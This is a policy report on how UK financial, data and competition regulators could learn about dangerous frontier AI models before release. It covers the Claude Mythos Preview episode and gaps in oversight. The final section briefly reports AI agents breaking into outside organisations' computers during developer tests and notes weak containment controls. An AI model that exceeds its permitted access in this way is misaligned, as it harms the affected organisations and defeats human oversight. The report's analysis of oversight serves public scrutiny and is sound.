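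If nothing goes wrong before launch, British companies can start using the model on day 42. A regulator could later try to designate the developer as a critical supplier if essential services came to depend on it. Doing this on day 1 would be much harder, because the model would have no customers for a failure to disrupt.

### Does any power depend on what a model can do?

The demands that the ICO, Ofcom and the CMA can make depend on personal data, services and markets, and a model's dangerous capabilities make little difference. Suppose the model in the example could still hack, but its developer had trained it without any personal data, sold it only as a programming tool and had a small market share. (Removing all personal data would be very difficult in practice.) The three regulators would then have almost no basis for asking about the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.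 If the model instead could not hack, but the personal data, online service and market power were all present, their powers would be almost the same as in the original example.

Regulators can still use data protection powers to stop an AI product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The ICO can issue enforcement notices under similar law, so a serious breach could in principle delay a launch in Britain. But the ICO would have little basis for issuing a notice to a developer that handled personal data well, even if its model were very dangerous in other ways.

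Criminal law comes closer to regulating what a model can do. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had singled out the ability to create child sexual abuse material, for which model developers would face a distinct criminal liability. For hacking, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program believing it is likely to help someone commit certain computer crimes. That belief would be hard to prove for a general-purpose model that most customers use for ordinary work. The offence also gives no regulator a right to examine a model before release.

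## What powers do the financial regulators have over an AI developer?

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have strong powers over banks and insurers, but weaker powers over their suppliers. They can question an AI developer mainly when it sells something to a financial firm. By December 2026 the Treasury had placed nine suppliers under the regulators' direct oversight, but none was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer with no financial customers in Britain has almost no duties to the regulators, even if criminals could use its model to attack British banks.

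### Inside and outside the perimeter

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a company needs permission to do certain kinds of business in the UK, such as taking deposits, selling insurance or advising people on investments. The Act calls a company with this permission an "authorised person". The regulators can make rules for it, question it, fine it and ultimately withdraw its permission. The Bank of England also supervises financial market infrastructure, including the clearing houses and payment systems that firms use to settle what they owe one another.

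Training an AI model or selling one to a bank does not require this permission. An AI developer is therefore normally outside the regulatory perimeter, like the company that makes the bank's spreadsheet software. A developer could come within it by doing regulated business itself, and chatbots are already close to doing so. MPs on the Treasury Committee heard concerns about unregulated financial advice from AI search engines misleading people, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*. But even a developer that needed permission to give investment advice would not need the regulators' approval for its model's hacking ability.

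### What the regulators can learn from a bank

Under section 165 of the Act, the PRA or the FCA can demand in writing that an authorised firm provide information or documents the regulator reasonably needs for its work. The PRA could ask a bank which AI models it uses, which it plans to buy, and what the developer has disclosed about their weaknesses. The bank can hand over only what it has, which may not include the developer's full test results.

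The regulators' rules require banks to collect some of this information in advance. When a bank outsources an important function, its contract should allow the bank and its regulators to inspect the supplier, and the bank should tell the PRA before the arrangement begins. Under the operational resilience rules, a bank must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and test whether it could stay within those limits in a "severe but plausible" scenario. In a July 2026 letter to the Treasury Committee, the Bank of England's Governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), wrote that frontier AI calls for more demanding scenarios, because attacks are likely to become faster and more complex.

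The PRA's principles on model risk apply to larger banks. A "model" here is any method that turns data into estimates or decisions, so a simple credit-scoring formula counts. These banks should keep a list of their models, have independent staff check them, and hold models they buy to the same standard as their own. *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) says the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI when it issued the principles in 2023.

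These checks concern the bank's own use of the model. A bank that buys a model to process mortgage applications will test whether it reads payslips correctly and treats applicants fairly. The bank has little reason to test whether the model could break into a rival's payment system, and probably lacks the staff to do so.

If the PRA or FCA doubts the bank's answers, it can use section 166 to require a report from an independent expert, known as a skilled person. The bank usually appoints the expert with the regulator's approval, but the regulator can appoint one itself. Anyone who supplies the bank with services connected to the matter must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so. An expert studying a bank's AI system could therefore question the company that supplied it.

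### When the regulators can question a supplier directly

Section 165 also covers some suppliers. Under the July 2022 text of Part XI of the Act, *Information Gathering and Investigations*, either regulator can send a notice to anyone who provides "any service" to an insurer. The FCA can also send one to suppliers to the investment firms whose finances it supervises.

The wording does not limit the questions to the service sold. If an insurer pays a developer for a chatbot, the PRA could arguably ask the developer about a different, unreleased model, if the PRA reasonably needs the answer for its work. The developer could object that the PRA's work is to keep insurers sound, not to check AI models. There is no public sign that either regulator has tried this. Oddly, the section has no equivalent provision for companies that supply banks.

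For those companies, the PRA can use section 165A, which covers anyone who provides a service to an authorised firm. The PRA's 2013 guidance, the *FINMAR Financial Stability and Market Confidence Sourcebook*, gave a software supplier as an example, so section 165A should cover a developer that sells a model directly to a bank. If the bank buys the model through a cloud company, the developer could argue that only the cloud company provides a service to the bank.

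Section 165A has a much stricter test than section 165. The PRA can question a supplier only if it thinks the service, the way the supplier provides it, or a failure to provide it poses, or is likely to pose, a serious threat to the country's financial stability. A model that several large banks relied on to make payments might meet this test, but a chatbot that drafts emails for one bank would not.

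The PRA must normally warn the supplier first, give reasons and consider its objections, though it can skip these steps in an urgent case. In its 2014 policy, *The financial stability information power*, the PRA also committed to considering whether it could get the information more easily elsewhere. It can collect information to pass to the Bank or the Treasury.

A developer that supplies no financial firm could receive a section 165A notice if the Treasury made an order naming it. The Treasury could make the order if it considered that the developer's activities seriously threatened financial stability, or were likely to. It could also make one to carry out a recommendation from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve the order first. In an urgent case the order could take effect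 immediately, but it would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved it.

Section 165A is the only route that does not require the developer to supply a financial firm. It would let the PRA demand information and documents, such as the results of hacking tests the developer had already run, but it does not clearly allow the PRA to demand the model itself or require new tests. Bailey described the Bank's response to frontier AI at length in his July letter without mentioning section 165A. He wrote that the Bank was "engaging directly with leading AI providers", which suggests that it was relying on voluntary conversations.

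### How the Treasury designates a critical third party

Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023 because many banks had come to depend on the same few technology companies. If one of them failed, it could disrupt many banks at once, even if each bank had managed its own contract sensibly.

The Treasury can designate a company only if the company provides services to at least one financial firm or piece of market infrastructure. The Treasury must also believe that failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It has to consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The listed factors do not include how dangerous the company's products might be if someone else used them.

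The process usually begins with a recommendation from the Bank, the PRA or the FCA, though the Treasury can act without one. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, the Treasury then writes to the company, which has three months to respond. The Treasury decides within another three months and tells the company which of its services are "material". The more detailed rules apply only to those services.

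Six months is a long time in frontier AI, since Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months of 2026. But designation applies to a company, not a particular model, so the delay would matter less for the company's later models.

### What a designated supplier must disclose

The regulators' November 2024 rules set out the detailed duties. A designated supplier must identify and manage risks to its systemic services, which are those whose failure could affect the financial system. It must test whether those services can withstand disruption, assess its own compliance and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Kennedys' *Strengthening operational resilience* adds that the supplier shares its annual self-assessments and test results with the financial firms that use its services.

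The regulators could receive some of this information before a change takes effect. Pinsent Masons' *‘Critical third parties’ face UK financial services regulation from 2025* lists matters that suppliers could have to report, such as planned technology projects, staffing or resource problems, and early-stage cyber incidents. A cloud company might have to tell the regulators if it planned to rebuild a payment service around a new AI model, but perhaps not if it only added the model to the products it sells.

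The regulators can also use their section 165 and 166 powers on a designated supplier and on other companies in its group. If they suspect a breach, they can appoint investigators and ask a court for a warrant to enter premises. The information they seek must be reasonably necessary for overseeing critical third parties, so they can't use these powers for a general safety review of a model.

The Treasury has designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind. Under the group rule, if Google Cloud planned to use a new Gemini model in a systemic service for banks, the regulators could question Google DeepMind about it directly. It is less clear whether the rule covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Large cloud companies own stakes in both, but whether this puts a developer in the same group depends on the Act's definition and the size of the stake.

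### Orders and sanctions

A regulator can order a designated supplier to do or not do something if this seems necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives. The order can take effect immediately if necessary. The Act restricts the regulators' rules to services for financial firms, but does not expressly limit these orders in the same way. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, the Bank could therefore try to order it to delay a model that threatened financial stability.

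This is the closest UK financial law comes to a power to stop a release, but nobody is known to have tested it for that purpose. The developer could challenge the order before a tribunal and would have a reasonable argument, because the government stated in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* that oversight covers only systemic services, not a company's wider operations.

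If a supplier breaks the rules, a regulator can publicly criticise it, set conditions on its services to financial firms, or ban it from providing them. The regulator can also forbid financial firms from using the supplier. The Act's chapter on critical third parties does not provide for fining a supplier.

Before imposing a ban or conditions, the regulator must be satisfied that doing so won't threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. This makes a ban hardest to use against the suppliers that the system relies on most. If most large banks kept their records with one cloud company, a sudden ban on using it could cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent.

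### Which suppliers has the Treasury designated?

The regime took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no one for the next 18 months. The first four designations began on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury announced five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| Announced | Designated companies | Main business |
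|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA, Oracle Corporation UK | Cloud computing |
| November 2026 | BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions, Form3 UK | Investment software, financial data and payments technology |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also build AI models, but the Treasury told MPs in a letter that it had chosen the first four suppliers for designation because they were the largest cloud providers to UK finance. The law firm HSF Kramer quotes the letter in *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The Treasury also stressed that designation was not a judgement on the quality or security of a supplier's services.

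The number could grow, since the Act sets no limit, but the Treasury expects it to stay small. The European Union designated 19 suppliers in the first round of its similar regime in November 2025. From 18 March 2027, financial firms will begin reporting their supplier arrangements and operational incidents under new rules, which will give the UK regulators better information for choosing candidates. In November 2026 the regulators began consulting on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

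Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said after the July designations that the government might one day need to consider designating specific AI companies. The Treasury has no legal basis for designating a developer until banks rely heavily on it, however capable its models are. The Mills Review, an independent study commissioned by the FCA, expected much of financial services' critical infrastructure to run on AI by 2030. If that forecast is right, a large AI developer could eventually meet the legal test.

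### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the replies

Hillier's committee studied AI in finance for a year before publishing *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The committee received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It concluded that the regulators' "wait and see" approach risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It worried about fraud, cyberattacks, unexplained decisions on credit and insurance, and AI trading programs all selling at once and deepening a crash. It also heard that British financial firms relied heavily on a few American technology companies.

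The committee made three main recommendations. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on AI, in which firms work through how they would cope with a crisis. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and which senior managers are responsible for harm. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

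The authorities replied in April. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description and said the Bank had invested heavily in studying the risks. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the Bank also planned to test whether AI trading agents would copy one another's behaviour. The FCA defended its preference for avoiding traditional rules and guidance, saying AI was changing too quickly, but agreed to share examples of good practice. The Treasury promised its first designations within the year. Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury.

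By December, the committee had achieved part of what it wanted. The Treasury had designated the large cloud companies, but no specialist AI developer. The FCA had published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. These can help firms see what the FCA expects, but they do not have the force of rules. Bailey wrote in July that the Bank was working to include AI in its stress tests of how the whole financial system would cope with a cyberattack. He expected these tests to give more weight to attacks that hit several firms or their shared suppliers at once.

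On 1 July, in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that Bank and FCA officials had also begun to question whether current frameworks could manage increasingly autonomous AI and growing cyber risks. The committee's recommendations would not require a developer with no financial customers to tell the regulators what its next model can do, because guidance and stress tests apply to financial firms and designation applies to their suppliers.

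### Two banks and one model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an independent American developer finishes training a model that is very good at both paperwork and hacking. The developer has never sold anything directly to a British financial firm. On 5 April a designated cloud company offers a preview of the model to a few customers, including Bank A, and on 10 May the model goes on general sale. Bank A starts using it to process mortgage applications on 1 July. Bank B never buys it, but on 20 July criminals use it to break into Bank B's systems.

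| Date in 2027 | What the PRA can learn from Bank A | What the PRA can learn from Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: training ends | Probably nothing about the model | Nothing about the model, though the PRA can ask about the bank's defences |
| 5 April: preview begins | The bank's plans for the model and whatever its supplier has disclosed | Still nothing about the model |
| 10 May: general sale | Also the results of the bank's own trials | Only what the public can find out |
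| 1 July: Bank A starts using the model | How well the model handles mortgages, with the supplier's help if the PRA orders an expert report | Only what the public can find out |
| 20 July: attack on Bank B | Whether Bank A has the same weakness | What the attackers did, but perhaps not which model they used |

The PRA can therefore learn something from Bank A five weeks before general sale, but only because the cloud company included the bank in its preview. Otherwise, the PRA might learn nothing until launch day. The regulators could also question the cloud company about its preparations if these affected its systemic services. They could question the developer too if it belonged to the cloud company's group.

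Most of what the PRA learned from Bank A would be about mortgages. If the answers were alarming, the PRA could restrict Bank A's use of the model, but the launch on 10 May would go ahead and the criminals could still become customers.

Bank B has no contract with the developer that would entitle it to information. The PRA can make sure that Bank B fixes security flaws quickly and can recover its systems, which would help against an attack using any model. But the PRA can't find out through Bank B in April that a model much better at carrying out attacks is about to become available. If the PRA orders an expert report after the attack, the developer has no duty to help the expert, because it supplied nothing to Bank B.

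The PRA would also find it hard to use Bank A's contract to investigate the threat to Bank B. Even if the developer counted as one of Bank A's suppliers under section 165A, the serious threat would have to come from the service it provides to Bank A, and here the threat comes from other people using the model. The PRA might argue that the developer offers one online service to everyone, so the way it provides that service also gives the criminals access. This would be hard to argue before the launch.

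Bank B could suffer even without an attack. Bailey explained that if models find many software flaws, banks could have to install fixes much faster and more often, which raises the risk of mistakes and outages. Bank B would face this problem as soon as someone began using the model to look for flaws in software the bank relied on.

The PRA would have a better chance if the developer in this example also sold an office chatbot directly to a British insurer. Section 165 might then let the PRA ask about the new model on 1 March, ten weeks before general sale, although the insurer's chatbot would have nothing to do with the danger to Bank B. The PRA's right to ask would depend on who the developer's customers were, even though the model's ability to harm Bank B would not change.

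Without such a customer, the Treasury could still make an urgent order naming the developer, but only if someone had told it that the model existed. The PRA could then demand the developer's test results before the launch.

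## How did the financial regulators learn about Claude Mythos Preview?

The Governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, spoke as if he had learned about Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's public announcement in April 2026. No public evidence shows that anyone told the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) beforehand, even though the AI Security Institute (AISI) received the model for testing. Over the following weeks, the regulators warned banks about the model, though most of those banks couldn't try it. By mid-July only a few banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK arms of American lenders.

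### The week of the announcement

Anthropic announced the model on about 7 April and gave it to roughly 40 organisations, nearly all of them American. One was JPMorgan Chase, a launch partner, so at least one large bank must have known about the model before the public did. Within days, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, had called in the heads of other large American banks to discuss it, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.

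Bailey gave his own account at Columbia University in New York on 14 April, which Reuters reported in *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He said it had been reasonable to see events in the Gulf as the latest challenge until "I think it was last Friday", when "you wake up to find" that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". That Friday was 10 April, about three days after the announcement.

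The remark was conversational and doesn't rule out that some of the Bank's staff had heard earlier. But in a letter to Parliament in July, Bailey wrote that the Bank had been focused on frontier AI and cyber risk "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model". He was defending the speed of the Bank's response, so he had good reason to mention any earlier warning. The FCA has given no comparable account.

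AISI published its test results six days after the announcement. That is very little time for the amount of testing it did, so it probably had the model beforehand. If so, AISI was already studying the model while the head of the Bank of England apparently knew nothing about it. Confidentiality terms may have stopped AISI from telling the Bank, or AISI may have told others in government who did not pass this on.

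### The April meetings

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were soon in "urgent" talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and major banks, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*, which cited the Financial Times. They worked through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where the authorities and large financial firms plan for disruption. The Bank and UK Finance, the banks' trade association, co-chair the group. Its members include eight of the biggest banks, four companies that run financial infrastructure, and two insurers. Computing did not list AISI as a member.

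CMORG met on 22 April, 15 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group concluded the financial industry was "prepared" for these developments. The companies agreed to use AI to defend themselves, for example to detect threats sooner and leave attackers fewer ways in. British lenders also raised Mythos with the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at a separate meeting that day.

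There was little evidence for the claim of being "prepared", because few of the companies are likely to have tried the model on their own systems. Five days earlier, executives at a big bank and a large financial infrastructure group, both based in Europe, said they had not yet been able to test it. One of them said it was "too early to know" how serious the threat was, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). CMORG also had a reason to sound calm, since public doubt from the largest banks could have worried their customers.

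Some of what Mythos found reached British companies indirectly. An executive at a large UK company told the Financial Times (*UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks*) that it had been talking to American companies with access to the model about the flaws Mythos exposed. Others were asking Microsoft for patches, the software updates that fix such flaws. A British bank could therefore fix a Windows flaw that Mythos had found without using Mythos itself. This would not have helped with flaws in software the bank had written itself, which no American company was likely to have checked.

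### Was the alarm overstated?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced some of the model's discoveries with older, cheaper models that were already public. The Next Web reported that David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, also expressed doubts. By the end of May, other experts had told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with the model were overstated.

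Aisle's work weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, but it should give banks little reassurance, because if cheap public models can find the same flaws, more attackers can too. Schneier also accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack. AISI, which had no product to sell, found Mythos furthest ahead at carrying out multi-step attacks, though only on an undefended network.

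Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, took a middle position. He found it "challenging" that the time needed to discover a flaw had fallen from months to hours or even seconds, but also saw a chance to fix many of the internet's hidden bugs.

### The joint statement of 15 May

The Bank, the Treasury and the FCA published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They judged that the hacking abilities of current models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and that the models worked faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They cited no evidence for this.

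Most of their advice was about ordinary security. Boards should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy. Firms should be able to fix many flaws quickly, and should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source code. They should limit what an intruder could reach and be able to recover from an attack. When deciding what to spend, they should account for old systems that their makers no longer support. They should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

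The authorities added in a note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie warned clients not to dismiss the statement for that reason. Its *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) predicted that supervisors would judge firms' existing controls against a more demanding threat, and advised firms to record why they had or had not adopted AI defences. On this reading, a bank that takes a month to install an urgent fix might face criticism in 2026 for a practice its supervisors had accepted the year before, although no rule had changed.

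The statement put no duties on Anthropic or any other developer. Bailey used his other role, as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to learn more from Anthropic. The FSB is an international body of financial authorities from major economies, including the United States and China. Anthropic agreed to brief its members on Mythos after Bailey personally asked it to, according to Mint's summary of a May Financial Times report, which cited two people familiar with the plan. Anthropic and the FSB declined to comment, so it isn't publicly clear when the briefing took place or what Anthropic said.

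Unlike AISI, the FSB's members would not be running the model, so they could not check the company's account of it.

### Did British banks get the model?

On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would have Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reported that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks asking for it. But about a week later Anthropic told the Financial Times that it would not commit to a timeline.

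The American government was at least partly why British banks had no access to the model. Mint reported that Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute it more widely. On 29 May Bailey said in a television interview that British banks still had no access. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported. He could not explain why the process differed between companies.

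According to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*, OpenAI gave nine major UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in early June. The model is designed to find security weaknesses. NatWest and Santander already had access through existing agreements. Large British banks therefore had a strong tool for checking their systems about two months after the Mythos announcement, though they had asked for Mythos.

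On 3 June, Figueiredo and Gerace reported that more financial firms were about to receive Mythos Preview (*More financial services firms to get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Nine days later the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, until the end of the month.

Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a Treasury-appointed "AI champion" for the financial sector, gave the clearest account of who had access. She told Reuters in mid-July that only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the UK operations of American lenders. The week before, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders still had no timeline for getting access. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company had begun to offer Mythos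 5 outside the United States.

A few banks in Britain had access by mid-July, three months after White's promise, but by then Anthropic was already offering Mythos Preview's successor. No public report establishes that a large British-owned bank ever received Mythos Preview.

The regulators could also have learned about the model from the few banks with access to it. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises UK arms of American banks and could have asked them what the model had found in their systems. Any answers would normally remain confidential.

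### Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee

Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, wrote to Bailey on 25 June to ask about frontier AI and cyber security. His reply of 9 July is the fullest public account of what the Bank thought and where it got its information.

Bailey said the danger was real but uncertain. Frontier models had planned and carried out attacks by themselves in tests, and finance was exposed because many firms shared suppliers and software. However, success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target. The most advanced models still struggled to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions. They could also be expensive to run at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions.

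He also wrote that people seemed to have used these models mostly for defence. By 22 May Anthropic claimed to have used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 "candidate" (suspected) vulnerabilities in open-source software. The number of real ones could be considerably lower.

This was more measured than the joint statement eight weeks earlier. The two documents are compatible because a model can outperform a skilled person at a set task and still fail against a bank that is watching for intruders. But Bailey did not expect these limits to last. He pointed out that safeguards against misuse do not always work, and that experts expected similar abilities to spread, including through open-weight models.

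He thought the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how quickly firms improved their defences, whether new abilities were more useful for attack or defence, and how soon criminals got the models. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had considered three possible futures with different levels of cyber risk. In all three, firms might have many more flaws to assess and fix.

Bailey said the Bank got its information from the firms it supervises, AI providers, AISI and the NCSC. The specific evidence he cited on models was already public. It consisted of AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities. He did not mention any confidential test results. He declined to disclose how prepared individual firms were, because that was supervisory information, and gave only a general assessment. MPs therefore couldn't tell from the letter whether most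 large banks were ready or only a few.

Bailey addressed his requests mainly to financial firms and other governments. The Bank was considering whether critical systems should have stronger means of recovery, such as a "bare metal rebuild" (reconstructing a system from blank machines in an isolated environment) or a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service while the main system was down. He also wanted closer international cooperation, including through the FSB and a group of G7 cyber experts that the Bank co-chairs with the US Treasury.

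He was more conciliatory about access than he had been in May, when he called it "very important". He accepted that some restriction was an important part of managing the risks, because the models could be used for attacks, but argued that countries needed to make more progress together. He did not ask for a legal power to examine a model before release.

Hillier had also asked who was in charge. Bailey replied that resilience was "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, government and national security authorities, with the Treasury as the lead department for the financial sector. This arrangement combines several kinds of expertise but leaves no single body clearly responsible for warning the sector about an unreleased model.

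### The letter to the Daily Mail

Two weeks later Bailey replied to a Daily Mail article by Connor Axiotes, who had described the Bank's cyber defences as unsophisticated. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) called that claim "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He said the Bank makes the firms it regulates prove their readiness through stress tests and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a firm's systems with its permission.

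He then wrote that the Bank had called for "stronger international coordination around testing frontier AI models before wider deployment". Most of his July letter to Hillier was about how banks should defend themselves once powerful models existed, but this call was about the models themselves. He did not explain who should do the testing or what should happen if a model did badly. In November he added that cooperation should involve China and cover testing before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

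### How AISI's findings reach a financial regulator

The simplest way for the regulators to learn about Mythos Preview was to read AISI's published results. These appeared around 13 April, so the Bank could have read them before Bailey spoke in New York. But AISI publishes only selected results, and the model had already been announced when these came out.

A second route is the NCSC, which exchanges technical information with AISI and supplies the Bank with threat intelligence and expertise. It also helped write the guidance on frontier AI that CMORG issued to financial firms in June. The NCSC can turn a secret finding into practical advice, for example by telling banks to fix a certain program immediately without revealing which model found the flaw.

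CMORG is a third route. Bailey wrote that in May it brought AISI and the NCSC together with firms and the financial authorities to discuss the new models, and that it later held a webinar for regulated firms. These meetings can reach many firms at once, but they are a poor place to discuss an unreleased model because competing companies attend. CMORG labelled its June guidance "TLP CLEAR", a marking for information that anyone may share.

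Finally, the Bank talks to AISI directly. Bailey wrote that it engages closely with AISI and can draw on its "guidance and expertise". This would be the best route for an early warning, but less is public about it than about the others. Bailey did not say whether AISI tells the Bank about models before their developers announce them.

The non-disclosure agreements that bind AISI's staff probably limit what they can tell the Bank. No published agreement sets out what AISI may pass to the Bank or the FCA.

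Suppose AISI finds on 1 March that an unreleased model can break into software that many banks use for payments. It can tell the developer, and it may be able to tell the NCSC, which is used to handling secrets. The NCSC could then help the software's maker fix it. The Bank might hear only that banks should install an urgent update on 20 March. That would help protect payments, but the Bank would still know too little to prepare for the model's other abilities. If the developer withholds the model from AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September, AISI has no test findings of its own to pass on before the launch.

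### The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum

In July 2026 the Bank set up a forum where financial institutions could compare their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) lists the members as deposit-takers and infrastructure companies that matter to the whole financial system, along with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC, but does not list AISI. The forum publishes its main findings so that other firms can learn from them, but the findings create no new regulatory expectations.

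The forum is for institutions whose groups are headquartered in the UK, but the few banks in Britain that Rees said had access to Mythos in July were mainly American-owned. The banks with the most direct experience of the model may therefore have been outside the forum.

On 2 September the Bank published an article for the forum on "harness engineering", which means building software, controls and human checks around a model so that people can use its results safely. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) notes that a related FCA review appeared the same day. Both covered how firms use models and defend themselves, and neither assessed whether a model was safe to release.

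### What the FCA found

For its review, the FCA asked financial firms how they were using, testing and preparing for models with hacking abilities, then summarised their answers. It wanted smaller firms especially to learn from the results. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* contains no new rules or guidance, and the FCA did not state how many firms took part or which models they used.

The firms' main difficulty was keeping up with the flaws the models reported. Human experts rejected many of them, but enough were real to put heavy pressure on the staff who had to fix them. Several firms said finding flaws faster was of limited use if the rest of the process could not keep pace.

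Firms also reported that models could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, a technique called vulnerability chaining. One flaw might reveal an employee's username, another might allow unlimited guesses at the password, and a third might let that employee's account change payment records. A bank that ranks each flaw separately could put off fixing all three. Some firms had therefore begun to prioritise flaws by the damage a whole attack could do.

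The firms said that the choice of model mattered less than the tools, controls and people around it. This is plausible, because a list of 1,000 suspected flaws is not much use to a bank that can't tell which are real. But the firms' view is weak evidence that missing out on Mythos did little harm. The FCA relied on firms' own reports and published no comparison of different models on the same systems. Firms that had never used Mythos could not say how much more it would have found.

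## Which models and which stages of development escape scrutiny?

UK authorities are least likely to examine a model while its developer is training it or using it only inside the company. They may also be unable to test an open-weight model before its developer publishes it, after which nobody can withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests run by the agents' developers, and some of the agents ran on models that the public could not use.

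The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave the fullest official account of these gaps in a report published on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) says the committee had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October, along with senior civil servants and four former employees turned whistleblowers.

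The committee identified ten gaps:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statutory power to get access to a model.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too few controls on training, internal deployment and containment (keeping a model inside its test environment).
5. No duty to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
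7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate rules on who is liable for harm and how victims get redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Liability rules mostly matter after someone has been harmed, though the prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful beforehand. The other nine gaps affect what the authorities can learn or do before a launch.

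### Each company sets its own limit

The government has set no threshold of its own for dangerous abilities. On the day of the October hearing, Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, said the misuse of AI he took most seriously was the development of biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. He did not say at what point developers should hold a model back.

To support the developers' assurance that they would not release unsafe models, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said of his company's "deployed models" that "we think they are safe".

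According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), the committee answered that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. Suppose two companies each have a model that takes over a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. The first company holds back any model that succeeds even once, while the second holds back only models that succeed in at least half of attempts. The second company therefore releases a model that may be just as dangerous as the one the first held back, and both have followed their own rules. Ten attempts are also too few for the second company to be sure that its model's true success rate is below its limit.

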